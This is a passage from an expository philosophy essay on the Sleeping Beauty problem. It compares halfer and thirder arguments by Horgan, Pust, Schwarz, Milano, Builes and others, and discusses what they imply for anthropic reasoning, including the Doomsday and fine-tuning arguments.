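Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 with one possible experience, 2/5 with two, and about 0.345 with ten. It approaches 1/3 as the number of possible experiences grows. Any real waking has a great many details, so in practice the method gives almost the same answer as the thirder's.

Independence is essential to this result. If r is the probability, given tails, that Tuesday's experience exactly repeats Monday's, the credence in heads is 1 / (3 − r). In the original puzzle the two wakings feel exactly alike, so r is 1 and the answer is 1/2. Beauty may still learn something new, such as the colour of the curtains, but she was as likely to see that colour after heads as after tails. The method therefore supports a credence close to 1/3 in a realistic laboratory, but not in the experiment as philosophers usually describe it.

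Ackermans objects that such models are too weak to represent Beauty's situation because they leave out the self-locating part of her evidence, that the researchers wake her today. Schoenfield's case supports this objection. If all fairies look alike and nothing else distinguishes the days, Beauty was already certain on Sunday that she would see a fairy on at least one day. Conditioning on that leaves her credence that she was blessed at 1/2, when it should be 9/10. Adding enough random detail to each day brings the answer close to 9/10, but it is hard to see why the fairy should count as evidence only if Beauty also notices something irrelevant, such as a noise in the corridor.

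### Credences conditional on a time

Milano keeps the self-locating part but changes what counts as a prior. The formula α / (1 + α) needs a value for α, Beauty's prior credence that it is Monday given heads, but she seems to have no such credence on Sunday, when she is certain that it is not Monday. Milano therefore defines Beauty's priors conditional on times, and compares her to someone packing for Vienna. The traveller cannot yet observe that it is chilly there today, but she can have a credence that it is chilly given that it is the day of her visit, and pack a sweater accordingly. Similarly, Beauty can have a credence that she is awake given that it is one of the two days of the experiment. If α is 1/2, that credence is 3/4, so she learns something when she wakes, and conditioning on being awake gives her a credence of 1/3 in heads.

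The traveller's case differs from Beauty's because the traveller could replace "the day of my visit" with a date, which would make her question an ordinary one about the weather. If Beauty does this, she gets "the researchers wake Beauty on Monday", which is certain, and "the researchers wake Beauty on Tuesday", which has a probability of 1/2. Neither is what she learns. She needs a credence about a "today" that could be either day. On Lewis's account of indexical belief, she can have this credence on Sunday, and Milano avoids dividing by zero by starting from conditional credences. On the other two accounts Pust considers, she cannot have any credence, even a conditional one, in a thought that is not yet available to her.

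Milano presents the result as a vindication of conditionalization, and it does vindicate a rule on which a person's credences should always equal her priors conditional on her present evidence. But Pust's target was a rule that takes a person's actual credences at one time to her credences at a later time. Beauty's actual credences on Sunday do not determine α. Milano sets it by indifference between the two days, and concludes that halfers and thirders disagree in a familiar way about which priors to choose.

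The framework does help us judge those choices. Lewis's answer requires α to be 1, with credence in tails divided evenly between the days. Beauty's prior credence that she is awake, given that it is Tuesday, is then also 1, although she knows that the researchers wake her on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails. The double halfer's figures require her to be certain that it is Monday both given heads and given tails, which contradicts the assumption that she does not know the day.

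### Changing the update rule

*Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) begins with shifted conditionalization, a revised rule that gives Beauty a Sunday credence to update from. A person's new credence in A should equal her earlier credence that A would be true after the update, given that her new evidence would be true then. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that it will be Monday when she next wakes, and her credence that the coin will have landed heads is 1/2. Under this rule, she should therefore wake certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads rather than 1/3.

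Schwarz does not think Beauty should take this route, because after tails she would wake on Tuesday equally certain that it was Monday. He proposes that on Sunday she choose the way of updating with the best expected accuracy, averaged over the occasions on which she will apply it. Heads gives one occasion, weighted 1/2, and tails gives two, weighted 1/4 each. Her best credences are then the same as Lewis's. On waking she has 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday.

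Ackermans found that they depend on when the researchers erase her memory. If she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, that waking is another occasion for the update she chose on Sunday, and it takes a share of the weight:

| Version | When the researchers erase her memory | Weights of H1, T1 and T2 | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only after tails | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |
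| Lewis | Monday night, after heads or tails | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Elga | Monday night, and Tuesday night after tails | 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/7 |

It is hard to believe that Beauty's credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday, when she will know that it is Wednesday. Ackermans strengthens this objection with a case in which she wakes on a million days after tails and immediately learns the date on all but the first two. Schwarz's rule then gives her a credence of about 0.999998 in heads when she wakes on Monday.

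Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over occasions that Beauty cannot tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 in all three versions, but 1/3 if she has lucid dreams, so a halfer who adopts it has a reason to deny that the dreamer's result carries over. The repair may be inadequate, however. If the researchers tell her on Monday what day it is, and on Sunday she gives equal weight to how accurate her credences will be after they tell her, the repaired rule gives about 0.42 on a standard measure of accuracy.

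Schwarz accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He denies that she should proportion her credence to that evidence alone, because he thinks her earlier beliefs matter too. His argument for 1/3 starts with what Beauty knows about the experiment, which on its own supports H1, H2, T1 and T2 equally, and then adds the fact that she is awake. It does not use any credence from Sunday or from a dream.

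## Can Beauty set aside her knowledge that she is awake, and what follows for anthropic reasoning?

Terry Horgan has defended 1/3 along similar lines since 2004. On his account, Beauty does not need an earlier credence in what she learns, because she can do her updating after she wakes. She sets aside, or "brackets", the fact that she is awake, works out how probable each situation is given everything else she knows, and then conditions on the fact she set aside. Horgan calls this synchronic Bayesian updating because it happens at one time.

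### Horgan's argument

Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, agrees that Beauty's new information, that the experimenters have awakened her today, is essentially indexical. When she sets this information aside, she also sets aside the fact that she is awake at all. She still knows how the experiment works and that today is Monday or Tuesday. Given this knowledge, H1, H2, T1 and T2 each have what Horgan calls a preliminary probability of 1/4. Conditioning on being awake today then rules out H2 and gives heads a probability of 1/3.

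Horgan's Beauty does the same calculation as Dorr's Beauty and Ackermans's dreamer, but she never actually has credences of 1/4, as they do for a while. Horgan does not think this matters, because anyone who conditionalizes starts from probabilities based on only part of what she now knows. Usually that part is everything relevant that she knew earlier. In Beauty's case it is not, but the calculation has the same form.

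Horgan uses the method to answer a 2006 challenge from Roger White. White replaces each scheduled waking with a device that has a chance c of waking Beauty when the researchers switch it on. If c is less than 1, she may sleep through the whole experiment, so on waking she certainly learns that she is awake at least once. The probability of this was c given heads and 2c − c² given tails, so conditioning on it gives heads a probability of 1 / (3 − c). This is 1/2 if the device never fails, 0.4 if it works half the time, and close to 1/3 if it hardly ever works. White argues that the right answer must therefore vary with c, whereas the thirder's answer is always 1/3.

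Horgan replies that Beauty knows something stronger, namely that the device has woken her today. The preliminary probability of being awake today is c/4 in each of H1, T1 and T2, so c cancels out and the probability of heads is 1/3 whatever the value of c. Elga cannot give this reply, because he holds that Beauty learns nothing relevant in the original experiment. Horgan's reply works only if H2 can have a preliminary probability of 1/4.

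### Why Pust gives H2 a probability of zero

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, argues that it cannot, because Horgan neglects what an epistemic probability is. We can set out the objection in five steps:

1. The probability of a claim, relative to some information, is the credence that a rational person would have in it if she had that information and no more.
2. A rational person who has any credences at all is certain that she is conscious now.
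3. Beauty knows that her sleep is dreamless, so she knows that in H2 she would not be conscious.
4. So nobody in Beauty's position could rationally give H2 a credence above zero.
5. So the preliminary probability of H2 is 0, and conditioning on being awake changes nothing.

The objection fails at step 3 for Ackermans's dreamer, because she is conscious in H2. Horgan's Beauty does not dream, so she cannot avoid the objection this way. But the objection shows only that she cannot reach her credences in H1, T1 and T2 by ruling out H2. It leaves open what those credences should be. They could be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or 1/3 each.

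Pust defends step 2 in an earlier paper, *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* (2007). The paper starts from the relevance account of evidence, on which E is evidence for H, given background knowledge K, when P(H | K and E) is greater than P(H | K). Taken literally, this implies that nothing we already know can be evidence, because E then has a probability of 1 and adding it to K leaves the probability of H unchanged. The usual remedy is to remove E from K. A detective who knows whose fingerprints are on a safe can ask how confident she was in her hypothesis before she found them, or how confident she would be if she had not found them.

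Nobody can set aside the knowledge "I exist" or "I am conscious", because there is no situation in which a rational person doubts either. Pust calls this the strong problem of old evidence. Some philosophers hold that rationality requires certainty only about logical truths. They often defend that requirement by arguing that anyone less than certain of a logical truth will accept a bet against it that she is bound to lose (a Dutch book). Pust answers that someone who bets against her own existence is also bound to lose, and can work this out without investigating the world.

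Milano defends giving a positive probability to states like H2, which a person could never discover she was in. Someone buying travel insurance gives some credence to dying in a plane crash, although she could never learn that she had died. The example shows that such credence can be reasonable, but it does not answer Pust. The traveller is certain that she is alive now and is unsure only about a later time, whereas Beauty would have to doubt that she is conscious while doubting it.

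### Evidential support without a believer

Horgan (2008) replies in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem* that it doesn't matter whether Beauty could be in such a situation. The 1/4 measures how strongly the information she keeps supports H2, and information can support a claim to some degree even if nobody could have exactly that information.

Suppose a porter works at the laboratory on both days but doesn't know which day it is or how the coin landed. The porter can assign a credence of 1/4 to "the coin landed heads and today is Tuesday", and should assign 1/3 to heads after learning that Beauty is awake today. Horgan could say that the same information supports the same conclusion for Beauty. A halfer will answer that their evidence differs, because the porter could have found Beauty asleep but Beauty could not have found herself asleep. The example shows how someone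 could reasonably hold the credence of 1/4, but it does not show that Beauty may use it.

*Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* already contains a reply to appeals to support. Philosophers who distinguish degrees of support from degrees of belief usually connect them with the rule that a rational person's credence in a claim should match the support her total evidence gives it. Pust argues that if degrees of support are credences someone could rationally have, "I exist" has a support of 1 and cannot raise the probability of anything. If they are not such credences, they no longer explain why raising a probability should count as evidence. The explanation was that E is evidence for H when knowing E makes it rational to be more confident of H, which requires a comparison with a possible state of not knowing E.

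In 2013 Pust applied this line of thought to Beauty. He argued that, on all three main accounts of indexical thought, essential parts of Horgan's argument conflict with the most plausible account of support, if support is to constrain credence.

The dilemma is less damaging to the answer 1/3 than to Horgan's explanation of it. The rule connecting support with belief applies to a person's total evidence. Beauty's total evidence includes her being awake, so her degree of belief has to match the final 1/3 and never the preliminary 1/4. Horgan loses the claim that waking makes Beauty less confident of heads than she would rationally have been without knowing she was awake. He also needs a reason for giving H2 as much support as the other three situations, since a halfer can propose a measure of support that gives H2 none.

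Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, offer a new argument for 1/3 that they say avoids two of the objections in Pust's 2008 paper. It relies on a broader rule they call generalized conditionalization, and in particular on conditioning on old information. Horgan (2015), in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*, explains that the broader rule extends the usual one in two ways. It can apply to possibilities that a person could not have considered earlier, and it lets her set aside something she has known for some time and then condition on it.

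Old information is promising because Beauty can set some of it aside without doubting that she is conscious. Suppose she stays certain that she is awake but sets aside the rule that she sleeps through Tuesday after heads. Someone who has never heard the rule can be awake and give a credence of 1/4 to H2, the hypothesis that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. If restoring the rule only eliminates H2, Beauty's credence in heads becomes 1/3.

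A halfer can still resist, because learning that a rule is in force may tell Beauty more than that H2 is false. Beauty might hold that the rule has no bearing on the coin, keep her credence in heads at 1/2 given the rule, and assign all of it to H1. The thirder has made progress, though, because the dispute is now about which preliminary credences are reasonable rather than whether anyone could have them.

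Pust raised several objections to the new argument in a 2014 reply. In a 2015 paper, Horgan denied that they undermine the argument but accepted that they show it needs elaboration in several places, and provided that elaboration.

### Knowing one's own credences

Pust's later paper on credal transparency takes the demand for a possible believer much further. Transparency requires an ideally rational person who has a credence of x in some claim to be certain that her credence in it is now x. Pust supports this requirement partly with another Dutch book argument, in which a bookie who knows only a person's credences can guarantee a profit from her if she is wrong about what they are.

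Take the sleeper from the example about rain, who went to bed with a credence of 0.44 that the street would be wet in the morning. If she was ideally rational, she was also certain of "my credence in a wet street is now 0.44". Call everything she knew at bedtime K, and let E be the claim that the street is wet that morning. The relevance account asks us to compare K with K and E. There are two ways in which she might have known E:

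- **At bedtime.** She would then have been certain of "my credence in a wet street is now 1", which contradicts something in K. Adding E to K, along with the self-knowledge that must accompany it, produces a contradiction, so P(H | K and E) is undefined.
- **In the morning.** She is then certain that her credence is now 1. If this contradicts what she believed about her credence at bedtime, she has given up part of K. If it does not, that is because "now" expresses a different proposition at each time, and she can no longer entertain the one in K. In both cases, her morning knowledge does not include all of K.

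The same reasoning works for any E of which a person is less than certain. So no ideally rational person's total knowledge could be a proper part of another possible body of total knowledge, and the relevance account, which requires comparing two such bodies, never applies. Pust is inclined to give up the account. He thinks one whole body of evidence can still support a hypothesis more strongly than another does. In his view, we mistake such comparisons for cases in which somebody adds a fact to what she knew.

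This result does not strengthen the case against Horgan in particular. If it is correct, a wet street is not evidence of rain in the relevance sense either, so Beauty's waking is no worse than ordinary evidence. A critic of Horgan might relax the demand by ignoring what people know about their own credences. The sleeper's bedtime knowledge would then be part of her morning knowledge, but still nobody would lack only the knowledge of being conscious. Pust rejects this move because it makes evidence depend on how confident someone would be in a state that no ideally rational person could occupy, which is also his objection to Horgan's 1/4. Anyone who makes an exception for the wet street needs a reason not to make one for Beauty.

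The demand for a possible believer therefore looks too strict in its general form. Pust's fallback also leaves the thirder a reply. If we may compare whole bodies of evidence, a thirder can say that what Beauty knows on Sunday supports heads to degree 1/2 and what she knows on waking supports it to degree 1/3. Horgan's preliminary probabilities would then be a way to calculate the second figure, and nobody would have to hold them as credences.

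Whether this answers the original puzzle depends on how we understand the puzzle. In the 2008 blog post *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty*, Schwarz objects that Horgan leaves out Beauty's memory of her Sunday credence, which she should trust if she has learned nothing relevant since. The post also reports David Chalmers's remark that Schwarz and Horgan may be asking different questions, one about how Beauty should revise her earlier beliefs and the other about what her evidence on Monday supports by itself.

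### One observer or two?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists or is making observations. Two principles dominate discussion of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist in some suitable class. Under the self-indication assumption, she should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, in proportion to the number of observers.

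Suppose a machine creates people according to the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates two people, one in room 1 and one in room 2. The rooms look the same from inside. You find yourself in one of them, knowing all this. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

On the self-sampling assumption alone, your existence does not favour either outcome, since there is an observer in both cases. Heads stays at 1/2, and you divide the other half equally between the two rooms. If you then learn that you are in room 1, heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If you add the self-indication assumption, tails gets twice the weight of heads because it produces twice as many observers, so heads starts at 1/3. Learning that you are in room 1 then raises it to 1/2. The first pair of numbers matches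 the Lewisian halfer's answers about Beauty, and the second matches the thirder's.

To reach 1/3 by conditioning on "I exist", you need a probability for not existing. Imagine that only two people could ever have existed and that you are one of them. Heads creates one of the two at random, and tails creates both. That gives four possibilities with a probability of 1/4 each:

- heads, and you exist;
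- heads, and you do not exist;
- tails, and you are in room 1;
- tails, and you are in room 2.

Conditioning on your existence rules out the second possibility and gives heads a probability of 1/3. This is Horgan's calculation with nonexistence in place of sleep. Pust's objection applies at least as strongly here, because a person can think at one time about being asleep at another, but nobody has ever been in a position to wonder whether she exists.

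A defender of self-indication can respond as a thirder can, by adopting the double weight for tails as a rule about which credences to start with, without claiming that her existence is evidence for anything. Pust's argument does not refute that rule, but she then needs another way to defend it.

### Which anthropic arguments are affected?

The most important case is a popular reply to the Doomsday argument. That argument says that a person's place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will end sooner rather than later. *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* uses a small version of the argument by Darren Bradley and Branden Fitelson, in which there will only ever be one, two or three people. Suppose you give each hypothesis a credence of 1/3 and then learn that you are the second person. The chance of being second is 0 if there is one person, 1/2 if there are two and 1/3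 if there are three. Your credence that there will only ever be two people rises to 3/5, and your credence that there will be three rises to 2/5.

Dennis Dieks, Ken Olum, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock reply to the Doomsday argument that your existence is also evidence, and that it favours larger populations. If we first weight the three hypotheses in the ratio 1:2:3, the two effects cancel, and learning that you are second leaves two and three people equally likely. Bartha and Hitchcock concede that the priors they need are "ones we literally could never have had", but they regard this as an ordinary problem of old evidence. Pust answers that in ordinary cases a person could have lacked the evidence, whereas here lacking it is logically impossible. If he is right, their reply fails, though the Doomsday argument may have other faults.

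Pust also rejects simple versions of the fine-tuning argument. Physicists have found that the constants of nature could apparently have taken a wide range of values, few of which allow life. Some philosophers count the fact that ours do allow life as evidence for God or for many universes. But if conscious life requires such constants, anyone certain of being a conscious being in this universe must also be certain that its constants allow life. Learning that they do therefore cannot raise the probability of either hypothesis. For the same reason, Pust rejects Richard Swinburne's arguments for God from the existence of finite things and of conscious persons.

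A well-known example seems to count against this. Twelve expert marksmen each fire twelve rounds at a prisoner, and all 144 shots miss. The prisoner surely has evidence that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to consider the matter if they had hit him. Pust agrees that he does. The prisoner knows that no bullet hit him, and even if he has lost all sensation, he knows that he exists after the squad has fired. Before the shots, he could doubt that he would survive them. A person's continued existence can therefore be evidence, and the same reasoning applies to Ackermans's survivor in June.

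This distinction gives Pust a good answer to the firing squad example, but it does not support the arguments he rejects. Once you exist, you are no more likely to survive until tomorrow if there are many universes than if there is one. The argument also does not affect the self-sampling assumption. Someone can know that she exists without knowing whether she is the first, second or third person, so she can still learn her place in the order.

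### Two other ways of limiting self-locating evidence

Bostrom rejects self-indication because of its consequences, not because of a claim about what people can doubt. Suppose physicists have two equally plausible theories, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. A philosopher who accepts self-indication can tell them to cancel the experiment that would decide between them, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom argues that thirders face the same difficulty. If tails led to a million wakings after Monday instead of one, Beauty's credence in heads would fall to 1/1,000,002, even if nobody had tossed the coin yet.

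These cases count against the weighting itself, including a version that does not treat existence as evidence, so they apply more broadly than Pust's argument. They are not decisive, because a thirder can accept the result about Beauty but might deny that what holds for one person's wakings also holds for the number of people in the universe.

Bostrom also rejects Lewis's 2/3 in favour of his own version of double halfing. According to *sleeping beauty should remain pure*, a LessWrong post, he reconciles it with conditionalization by counting five positions instead of three. Besides H1, T1 and T2, in which she does not know the day, there are two in which she knows that it is Monday, one after heads and one after tails. Learning the day moves her into one of these new positions, so she is not just eliminating T2 from the original three. But all learning moves a person from not knowing something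 to knowing it. If that alone excused Beauty from conditionalizing, it would excuse everyone, much as transparency threatens every ordinary case of evidence.

Builes reaches the same credences from time-slice rationality, the view that what a person should believe now does not depend directly on what she believed earlier, and does not depend at all on whether she is the same person as someone at another time. Builes imagines that after tails the researchers wake a perfect duplicate of Beauty on Tuesday instead of Beauty herself. If each person tries to minimize her own total error, the best credence in heads is 1/2 in this case but 1/3 in the original, and the only relevant difference is whether the two wakings belong to one person. Minimizing the average error gives 1/2 in both cases.

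Builes therefore prefers the average. A thirder could also treat the two cases alike by adding up the errors of everyone who might be in Beauty's position, which gives 1/3 in both. Builes replies in effect that Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present self. But her present self's expected accuracy depends on how likely she is to be in each situation. Builes weights heads by its chance of 1/2, while a thirder would use 1/3.

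Builes concludes that essentially indexical information never bears on non-indexical matters. This excludes more than Pust's argument does. In the small Doomsday case, you would learn from "I am the second person" only that there are at least two people, which leaves two and three equally likely. The cancelling reply was meant to give the same result, and this way of reaching it does not require anyone to doubt her own existence. Builes also accepts the double halfer's odd credence in Titelbaum's second-coin case, on the ground that "today's toss lands heads" is itself merely indexical.

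Schoenfield's fairy case counts against the principle. Whether Beauty was blessed at birth is not an indexical matter, so on Builes's view learning "I see a fairy today" could not raise her credence that she was blessed from 1/2 to 9/10.
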